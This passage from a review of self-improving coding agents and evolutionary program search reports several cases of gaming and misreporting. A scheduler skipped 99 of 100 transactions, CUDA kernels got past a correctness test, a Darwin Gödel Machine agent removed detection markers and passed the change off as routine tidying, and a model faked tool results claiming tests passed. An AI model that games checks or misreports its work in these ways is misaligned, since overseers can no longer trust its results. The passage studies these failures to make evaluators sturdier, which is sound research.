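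In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, excluding any the search had used. The evolved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design. It solved only one more task than SWE-agent, so "human-level", the phrase in the paper's title, is a fair description of the result.

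### Sharing discoveries between lineages

In both the DGM and HGM, a useful tool passes only from parent to child. If one lineage develops a better editor and another a better way to run tests, no agent gets both unless one lineage also develops the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by selecting two parents at a time and showing each the code changes, failed attempts and test results of both. Each parent then produces a child.

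To avoid pairing near-copies, the system ranks agents by

score × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets that its four most similar neighbours solve. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.10, while one with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12 and ranks higher.

Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the DGM, using the same models and about the same number of agents.

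| Measure | DGM | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 9 | 17 |

The tool counts support the explanation that sharing helps. The DGM also discovered the four tools its best agent lacked, but in other lineages. A run of either system cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

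The two scores in the SWE-bench comparison may come from different sets of tasks, which would weaken the comparison. A score of 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, whereas 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The scaffold also does not account for all of the group system's rise from 20.0% to 71.0%, because the researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. They made the same switch for the DGM version, so it affects the size of the rise more than the comparison.

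Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents' code. The group system repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for the DGM. But the researchers had paired each damaged agent with a working relative, so the group system had a correct example to learn from.

### Scores in 2026

The DGM's figures from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The first agent in HGM's larger experiment had only a shell tool, less than the DGM's first agent had, yet it solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. The DGM's best agent had reached 50.0% after 80 iterations. The two scores come from different selections of tasks, but they suggest that a newer model can improve results as much as a two-week search for a better scaffold.

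Scaffolds still matter, at least for smaller models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, from 50.8% to 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark by changing only the scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold reached 96.9%. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Qwen agent also solved 78.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks that Wang and colleagues had used.

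Liu and colleagues attribute their gains to better evidence for each edit. The DGM bases each change on one failure, which may have been an accident. Their system can show an agent its records from two tasks, which makes a recurring weakness easier to spot. It can also show the agent how one from another lineage handled a task it failed, which resembles the sharing in Group-Evolving Agents.

Polyglot scores are above 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish between agents. Further gains would be weak evidence of whether these agents are still getting better at improving themselves.

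### What stayed fixed

The DGM could edit only its scaffold. The foundation model's weights stayed fixed, so any skill the model lacked had to come from tools, extra attempts or better instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest rewriting the training script to update the model itself as future work. They left it out because training a foundation model takes so much computation. HGM also kept the weights fixed, and Wang and colleagues suggest changing them as a next step.

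People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive, and the agents were not able to change them. These rules are ordinary code, so a coding agent could in principle edit them. But testing a new rule requires running a whole search with it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could take exponentially more computation.

*Hyperagents*, which shares two authors with the DGM paper, let agents change the step that decides what to improve. Each agent contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents, and it can rewrite either. The agents added a lasting memory and records of their own performance. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying code,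 which is more direct evidence of learning to improve than a higher coding score. But the model and the tests were still fixed, the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments, and *Hyperagents* states that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The benchmark, the remaining fixed part, defined improvement for every agent in the DGM's archive, and no agent could replace it with a harder or more suitable test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which the evaluators evolve too.

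## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: letting the evaluator change too

A fixed benchmark can guide a search only while it separates better agents from worse ones. Suppose agents A and B both solve all 60 tasks in a benchmark, but on harder tasks A would solve 70% and B only 40%. A rule that picks parents by score would treat them alike. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick neither, because it excludes agents with perfect scores. Some later agents may still improve by luck, but the search doesn't favour them. This limit is the evaluator ceiling. An evaluator that fails almost everything has a similar problem, because good and bad agents all score about zero.

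*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a search that replaces its evaluator as it runs. Its first author, the PhD student Alex Iacob, says that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it" (*The Red Queen hypothesis*, University of Cambridge news article, July 2026). The name "Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

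### Three rules for replacing an evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) takes its archive and clade scores from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). Each entry in the archive holds the code of several agents, such as one that writes scientific papers and one that reviews them. Another agent edits this code, including its own. The writer's score is the share of its papers that a reviewer accepts, and the reviewer's score is the share of real conference decisions it predicts correctly. The search gives the two roles equal weight.

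Within each phase of the search, called an epoch, a single frozen reviewer judges every writer. Clade scores pool results from many agents, which makes sense only if all the agents are judged by the same standard. If a lenient reviewer accepts eight of one writer's ten papers and a strict reviewer accepts five of another's, the totals do not show who writes better.

At set checkpoints, other reviewers from the archive can challenge the frozen one. A challenger replaces it only if it does better on trusted examples, which the paper calls the anchor. Without this outside standard, the easiest way to raise the writers' scores would be to promote a reviewer that accepts everything.

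The comparison also accounts for small samples by scoring each reviewer on a cautious estimate of its accuracy. For a reviewer with S right answers and F wrong ones, the score is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 0.64, so it does not replace a current reviewer that is right on 40 of 50 and scores about 0.69. The current reviewer also stays if the scores are tied.

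After a reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it. Otherwise, a mediocre writer praised by a lenient old reviewer could stay ahead of a better writer judged only by a stricter new one. The system keeps scores from fixed tests, which do not depend on the reviewer.

After scores are deleted, some agents need testing again. The RQGM limits this retesting by doubling the interval between checkpoints, so the number of scores exposed to deletion over a run is at most twice the number of evaluations. The main runs had 12,288 evaluations each, so the limit for each was about 24,600. If the reviewer could change after every evaluation, the limit would be about 75 million.

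The researchers tested these rules by switching them off in separate paper-writing runs with a smaller model. With a fixed reviewer, the writer ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted, an example of the evaluator ceiling. In the run that kept old scores, a replaced reviewer came back into use, and later replacements stopped as outdated evidence built up. The ranking of agents also barely changed after a replacement, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

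### What the acceptance rates show

In the paper-writing experiment, each writer received the title and abstract of a conference submission and wrote a paper to match. The initial writer was a single call to GPT-5.5 with no tools, so it could not run the experiments a paper might describe.

The baseline was HGM with a fixed reviewer from Sakana AI's automated research system and agents that could also edit their own editing code, as in *Hyperagents*. Four AI reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer.

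| AI reviewer | Baseline writer | RQGM writer, similar search cost | Best RQGM writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| HGM baseline | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| RQGM | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The two RQGM writers' averages are 1.78 and 1.86 times the baseline writer's. The best RQGM writer took about five times as many search tokens as the baseline writer, but the RQGM writer that used fewer tokens achieved nearly all of the same gain. Every reviewer rated the RQGM writers higher, including the three reviewers that did not come from the RQGM run. Without the RQGM's own reviewer, the ratios are still about 1.64 and 1.70.

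These figures show only that this panel accepted the RQGM's papers more often. All four reviewers were GPT-5.5 with different instructions, and GPT-5.5 also wrote the papers, so the reviewers may share its blind spots. They also disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so the 40.5% average is a poor guide to how many a real conference would accept. No human experts judged the papers, and a persuasive paper can still report false results.

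The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its writer evolved under the Sakana reviewer. That reviewer accepted only 1% of the writer's final papers, which gave the search very little signal for selection. A fixed reviewer of moderate strictness might have produced a better writer. The experiment does not separate the effect of changing reviewers from the effect of having a more useful one.

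### A reviewer that learned to reject AI papers

AI reviewers tend to favour AI-written text. The HGM baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, the researchers collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score comes from correctly accepting human papers, a quarter from correctly rejecting human papers, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI papers.

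The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but agreed with only 80 of 100 real conference decisions, compared with 88 for the baseline's reviewer. The researchers judged this loss acceptable because they wanted a reviewer that writers would find harder to fool. Nobody had checked whether each collected paper deserved rejection, so the reviewer could also have learned from the reward to reject good AI-written work.

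### Proofs graded against human marks

The proof-grading result is easier to interpret because people had already marked the proofs. The AI graders saw a reference solution and gave each Olympiad proof a mark out of seven. The RQGM's grader was 9% more accurate than earlier self-improving agents, and the search that found it used a third as many tokens as the baseline. The test set had 100 proofs, so the gain is at most nine proofs.

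The grader reached its final form in two edits. The first added instructions to list the key steps of a proof and be strict about gaps. The second added instructions to give credit for valid approaches that differ from the reference solution, and for standard theorems cited without much explanation. This brought the grader's marks closer to those of human graders.

It is less clear that better grading led to better proofs. Three AI graders, including the RQGM's own, marked the proofs that each agent below wrote for 20 Olympiad problems.

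| Proof writer | Average mark, all graders | Average without the RQGM's grader | Proofs with full marks, all graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed system | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best RQGM agent | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The RQGM agent's lead over the human-designed system disappears without the RQGM's own grader. Its lead over the HGM baseline remains, but 20 problems are too few to confirm it.

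### Code review and a cheaper search

In programming, the RQGM used a code reviewer alongside ordinary tests. On Polyglot, its best agent solved 119 of 166 new tasks, compared with 116 for the baseline. That difference is tiny, although the RQGM used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

In a run on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, a better score on the anchor did not always make a reviewer more useful. One reviewer scored 0.36 on the anchor, compared with about 0.22 for most earlier ones, but it accepted 92% of the changes that passed the tests and 92% of those that failed. The final reviewer scored 0.48 and accepted 35% of passing changes and 21% of failing ones, so it did distinguish between them but still rejected about two-thirds of the working code. The run's best coding agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, against 75.0% for the baseline.

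The researchers also tried splitting the paper-reviewing search between two models to reduce its cost. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, did the agents' reviewing and writing during the search, and GPT-5.5 guided the improvements. This cut the search-token cost by about 13 times and came close to the accuracy of a search that used only GPT-5.5. The final test ran the reviewers from both searches on GPT-5.5, so it shows that the cheaper search found good instructions, not that Nemotron reviews papers as well as GPT-5.5 does. Nic Lane, who supervised the work, told the University of Cambridge that this was "a narrow result".

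### The ceiling that remains

Co-evolution moves the evaluator ceiling but does not remove it. If the anchor has N equally weighted examples and each new reviewer must get at least one more right in total than the reviewer it replaces, the reviewer can be replaced at most N times. Replacement stops once a reviewer gets every example right. Long before then, reviewers may start to learn mistakes in the anchor, since conference decisions are an imperfect guide to quality.

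*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* suggests that further progress must come from objectives added on top of the anchor, such as the reward for rejecting AI papers. People chose that objective, the anchor and the agents' roles.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

An evaluator can improve while the task stays the same, but researchers in open-ended search have also tried to automate the choice of task. In 2019, a group at Uber that included Joel Lehman introduced POET, which evolved obstacle courses together with the programs that controlled a simulated two-legged robot. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for existing controllers. It also tried controllers from one course on others, and some solved courses that training from scratch could not. The researchers chose the possible kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, and set the threshold at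 which a course counted as too hard.

OMNI-EPIC, published in 2024 by a group including two of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators, removed the fixed list of obstacles. A foundation model described each new task and wrote code for the simulated world, including the success check. A model also judged whether the task was interestingly different from similar earlier ones. The researchers still chose the simulator and robots and wrote the instructions. The idea of what is interesting also came indirectly from people, through the models' training on human writing.

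### Finding code worth optimising

For ordinary software, a profiler offers a more practical way to choose targets. It records how often each function runs and how long it takes, which shows where faster code would matter most. *SysLLMatic* (2025) used profiles to select functions or classes for a language model to optimise. *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected this step to an evolutionary search at the software company Salesforce.

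Their system selects a Java function if its total running time or its number of calls exceeds a threshold. The model may edit that function. It can read the function's callers and the code the function calls, but it can't change them. In the main experiment, the system worked on seven functions from Salesforce's production code. The evolved versions ran 15.22 times as fast on average, compared with 7.12 times for versions written with a single model call per function.

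| Function | Speed-up, single call | Speed-up, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| `filterMap` | 42.31 | 90.34 |
| `getInstanceIdMutations` | 1.58 | 8.44 |
| Average of the other five | 1.19 | 1.56 |

Most of the average speed-up comes from `filterMap`, which originally searched a list each time it checked an item. The evolved version used a hash set, a data structure that can usually find an item in one step. For two collections of 1,000 items, this replaces up to a million comparisons with about 2,000 steps. Without that function, the average speed-up from evolution falls to 2.70. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of evolutionary search, because the single calls used Claude 4 Sonnet while the search used four other models.

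As with Gemini's training kernel, the saving for the whole application depends on each function's share of the total running time. Borra and colleagues do not report that saving, and they did not compare the profiler's choices with those of experienced engineers.

They also tested the search on Apex, Salesforce's own programming language. Over 20 attempts, the full system produced an average of 19.5 programs that passed all the tests, compared with 7.9 for the basic version. The best quality score hardly changed, rising from 0.942 to 0.950. This experiment measured the search and repair steps, so it gives no evidence about the automatic choice of targets.

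Profiling works here because people have already decided that running time is what matters. They also set the thresholds, wrote the tests and chose which workload to record. A profile taken on a quiet weekend could point to different functions than one taken during a sales rush. *Grounding Agent-Driven Code Optimization in Production Telemetry* (2026) therefore captures real calls to a function from live traffic, and warns that letting an agent invent the benchmark from its own assumptions would defeat the purpose.

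### Finding a cheap substitute for the real test

When a result is impractical to measure for every candidate, or impossible to observe, a search needs a proxy evaluator, an easier test whose scores stand in for the real ones. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) used one to evolve programs that estimate the effect of a treatment. Real data never show what would have happened to a treated person without the treatment, so the search used a score calculated from observable outcomes.

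On benchmarks where the true answer was known, the correlation between proxy and true scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.97. The clearest failure was the benchmark at 0.50, where a linear fit to the proxy accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the true scores. *InferenceEvolve* calls the design of good proxies an open problem.

*Janus* (2026) evolves the proxies along with the programs. It judges each proxy by how well its top choices match the best programs in an archive of real results. This measure is more useful than average accuracy because a search gains little from ranking bad programs correctly. When a proxy selects a program for the resource-intensive test, the outcome raises or lowers that proxy's influence over similar programs, so a proxy can lose influence over one type of program and keep it over another.

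DuoDiscover (October 2026) searches jointly for a target and a proxy evaluator that is easy to run. This adds the risk that the search will settle on a target that is easy to measure instead of one that matters. Checking the proxy against real results can show whether it predicts them well, but people still have to decide which results are worth having.

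## A scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions: exploiting the evaluator

Even when people choose a worthwhile goal, the scoring code may leave out part of what they meant. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) describes an example from a benchmark for comparing evolutionary search systems. The task is to order 100 database transactions so that they all finish quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99.

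### The missing check

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database must carry out as a unit, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. Transactions that use different data can run at the same time, but when two of them change the same record, one has to wait. A good order keeps the waiting short. The makespan is the time it takes to finish everything on the schedule, and the score is

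1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

Each program had to list the transactions in three workloads of 100 transactions each, in the order they should run. The evaluator checked that no list repeated a transaction, but not that each list contained all 100. With five transactions numbered 0 to 4, such a check rejects the list 3, 0, 3 but accepts both 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 and a list that contains only 3.

Oved and colleagues ran three search strategies 40 times each, with the same model and evaluator. The table shows the best program from each.

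| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

Dropping transactions shortens the makespan, and each further unit of reduction adds more points than the last. Cutting the makespan from 227 to 226 adds 19 points, while cutting it from 47 to 46 adds 443. To score 21,277 without dropping any transactions, a program would have to finish all 300 in the time AdaEvolve's program took for three.

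Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark at the University of California, Berkeley, had called this kind of check easy in *Barbarians at the Gate*. Their example was verifying that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Here, one line of code could have compared the sorted list with the numbers from 0 to 99, but someone has to think of writing it.

### Why forty runs exposed the flaw

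Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scheduled just one transaction per workload. A single run picked at random would have had a 5% chance of showing the exploit, and three runs would have had a 15% chance. Researchers in this field usually report between one and three runs. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran each of its experiments on this task three times, and its highest average score was 4,239. That average looks unremarkable, but it doesn't show whether any of the programs behind it skipped a few transactions.

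The two exploits also distorted the comparison between strategies. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. Oved and colleagues kept the flawed programs in their results so that the results would be comparable with earlier work, and they argue that exposing such flaws is another reason to do many runs.

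OpenEvolve's milder exploit is harder to notice. Its best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. The program's score was 13% above EvoX's, which looks like an ordinary improvement, whereas a score four times any earlier result would raise suspicion.

### How selection spreads an exploit

An exploit that appears only once can still dominate the choice of parents. Suppose an archive holds 99 legitimate programs that each score 4,300 and one exploit that scores 21,277. Under the exponential selection rule described earlier, with a temperature of 1,000, the exploit is about 24 million times as likely to become a parent as any one legitimate program. The strategies in this experiment choose parents in other ways, so the figure is only an illustration.

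Programs derived from the exploit skip the same transactions. An edit that restores some of them usually lengthens the makespan and lowers the score, so selection works against repairs. In systems that show the model high-scoring programs as inspiration, the exploit also becomes an example to follow. Islands may only delay the exploit's spread, because resets like FunSearch's copy the best program from one island to another.

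*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) measured this effect on the same scheduling task. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. In three runs, programs using the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, so the analysis had to exclude those runs.

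### CUDA kernels that avoided the correctness test

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. The system took operations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and evolved faster kernels that were supposed to give the same output. Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside tests failed to confirm them, and by 24 February the company had admitted that the system could cheat, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

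The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let a small percentage of kernels avoid the correctness test. The team says that it checks its best kernels on a range of inputs, but a Twitter user identified the exploit. The search gave the model up to five kernels that had passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next attempt. A kernel that passed falsely could therefore influence later ones.

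Sakana AI strengthened the evaluator, but the benchmark had other weaknesses. Some tasks had correct outputs so close to zero that the error in a wrong answer, even one of all zeros, could pass as rounding error. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found that some kernels gained false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times from such loopholes. When they excluded the affected tasks, their new system's average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

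### A perfect score for removing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an exploit in a side experiment on invented tool calls. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the false record stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

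Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents without this fault. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. A hidden scoring function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 1 on a task for avoiding imitation, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

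Over 150 iterations, the second-best agent reached 1.67 by making real progress. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls and tried methods such as deleting results that no tool had produced. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the underlying problem. It had stopped writing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the scoring function had nothing to detect.

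A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, which on a quick reading could pass for routine tidying. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change in an agent's lineage. They found that such exploits were more common when the agents could see the scoring functions. Hiding the functions did not prevent this one, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

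### Stronger validity checks

Cheng and colleagues recommend evaluators that test correctness, efficiency and robustness, and include adversarial tests to expose shortcuts. Their own searches had produced several exploits. One task was to spread the parts of a model, called experts, evenly across chips. A program achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so the team added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

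*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar omission. Its programs chose which stored data a language model should keep when memory runs short, but the evaluator did not check how many items they kept. An evolved program removed the line that limited this number. The researchers then added the check to the evaluator and repeated the test.

An evaluator can reject an incomplete answer or merely lower its score. Cheng and colleagues prefer lower scores for invalid programs, because a failed program may contain an idea that helps later ones. In the scheduling task, the penalty would have to outweigh the time saved. AdaEvolve's program saved 181 units of time compared with EvoX's by dropping 297 transactions, or about 0.6 units per transaction. Adding one unit to the makespan for each missing transaction would reverse the ranking:

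| Strategy | Makespan with penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 245 | About 4,065 |
| AdaEvolve | 343 | 2,907 |

But a program might still improve its score by dropping only the transactions that cause the longest waits, if each omission saved more than one unit. It would be safer to let incomplete programs serve as parents but never as the final result.

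Checks also protect only against failures someone anticipated. In Cloudcast, another task from the Berkeley benchmark, programs plan cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found plans that passed a completeness check but were priced at a fraction of their true cost. The simulator had taken the prices from the copy of the network that the program submitted instead of from the original. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, and only comparing the two networks revealed the problem.

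### Held-out tests

A held-out test, which uses cases not used in the search, can expose programs that have adapted to particular examples, including those that memorise answers. When Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for renting cheap cloud machines that can be withdrawn at any time, rules evolved on only one pattern of availability did worse on new workloads. More varied examples reduced the problem.

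*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana AI had used, the score improved on the visible tests but not on the held-out ones. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but some may be ordinary overfitting, in which a program fits the visible examples too closely without exploiting any flaw.

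New test cases would not have caught the scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions, because it would have done the same on any new workload and the evaluator would again have given it a high score. A held-out test needs a sound evaluator as well as new data.

A held-out test also loses its value if the search can learn from the results. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for improving agents' scaffolds, therefore runs its held-out tests only after the search has made its final choice, and returns none of the results to the model that makes the improvements.

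### Evaluators the search cannot edit

Cheng and colleagues advise starting with small edits inside marked blocks, because exploits became more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files. In a task that involved placing models on GPUs, one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In Cloudcast, a rewritten program left out some of the data it was supposed to send, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

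Marking a block as editable does not always protect the code around it. The program that kept too much data had changed a function that a comment marked as outside the editable block. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, OpenEvolve does not enforce those boundaries when it applies small edits, and its default prompt does not mention them. The system that applies an edit therefore has to reject changes outside the block.

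Stronger isolation between the program and the evaluator prevents tampering. Evo-Bench, for example, gives each agent a fresh workspace and a copy of the task without the answers or scoring information. But isolation does not correct a bad rule in the evaluator. AdaEvolve's program did not have to tamper with anything, because the evaluator accepted a short list of transactions as a valid answer.

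### Reading the winning programs

A person who knows the task would probably notice a scheduler that returns only one transaction. Reading the programs also revealed exploits in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), where some Cloudcast programs used the evaluator to try out answers instead of planning routes properly. Programs without exploits reached about 0.01 and those with exploits usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cut-off is crude because it would also discard a real breakthrough and would miss an exploit that raised the score as modestly as OpenEvolve's.

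People can't read every program a search produces. The programs in *Let the Barbarians In* averaged between 262 and 458 lines, depending on the search system, and 40 runs of 200 iterations produce 8,000 candidates. If people read only the winning program, an exploit may already have misdirected most of the search.

A model can read more candidate programs than a person can. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a separate agent inspects every candidate that passes evaluation, and any it flags cannot become a parent. But models make mistakes. The ones that Lange, Sun and colleagues built to spot faulty kernels were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. If a model is right 80% of the time and 1% of 8,000 candidates are exploits, it would catch 64 of the 80 exploits but wrongly flag 1,584 legitimate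 programs.

Asking the model to criticise its own work is no more dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not consistently reduce it on ALE-Bench and made it worse in some settings.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* recommends recording the share of the task each candidate completed, which would make any review easier. Its own audit required rerunning programs to get this number.

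## Simple sampling compared with evolutionary pipelines

A sound evaluator can confirm that a winning program is good, but it can't show that evolutionary search was needed to find it. The same model might have written an equally good program if asked enough times. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this possibility, mainly against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped with the runs, so ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to have been set up carelessly.

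### How ShinkaEvolve spends its samples

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed *ShinkaEvolve* to find good programs with far fewer candidates than earlier systems. They kept the islands and the archive but changed how the system picks parents, filters children and chooses a model for each edit.

One rule for choosing parents ranks an island's programs and gives the program at rank r a chance proportional to r^(−α). With three programs and α = 1, the chances are 55%, 27% and 18%. Setting α to 0 makes them equal, and a very large α always picks the best program. The rule that worked best in the paper's tests favours programs with high scores and few children, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule. But it compares each score with the island's median instead of a fixed 0.5, so it can still distinguish the best programs after all the scores have risen.

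ShinkaEvolve filters child programs for novelty before running them. It turns the child's editable code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If any similarity exceeds 0.95, it uses a model to check whether the child is meaningfully different. The filter saves evaluations, but not the compute already used to generate the edit.

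ShinkaEvolve also learns which of several models to call. A model receives a reward of exp(gain) − 1 when its edit scores higher than both the parent and the starting program, and zero otherwise. Before rescaling, one gain of 1 gives a reward of 1.72, while ten gains of 0.1 give a total of 1.05. The rule therefore favours models that occasionally make a large improvement.

On packing 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after 150 candidates, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Lange and colleagues also tested simpler ways of choosing parents. Always editing the starting program did worst, while always editing the best program improved results quickly and then stalled.

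### Two baselines that ignore fitness

The first baseline, independent sampling, sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. In each later generation of 20, every prompt also contains three programs drawn at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations, it restarts from scratch.

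Neither baseline uses scores to decide which programs to build on. In the second, though, the prompt lists each earlier program's score, so the model can still give more weight to the better ones.

Gideoni and colleagues tested each method on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models, a prompt with little domain knowledge and a budget of $20 per problem. That budget covered 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve.

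| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
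| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three, so it performed roughly as well as ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because each test of all three methods cost over $70, and a second run could have changed several of these results. The sampling baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because most of their samples can run in parallel.

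The pattern was similar in two other domains. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, and independent sampling beat it in two. Both baselines needed an extra debugging step because first attempts almost never ran. Each baseline also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten algorithm-design problems from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that with so few programs, ShinkaEvolve may have lost time on small edits or followed one poor idea for too long.

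### What a hint is worth

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result, recommends circles of different sizes with some in the corners, and names SciPy routines that can optimise the radii. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task.

Six runs are weak evidence on their own. If the advice made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three advised runs would succeed one time in five. However, the result agrees with the larger effects of hints that Georgiev and colleagues saw in AlphaEvolve.

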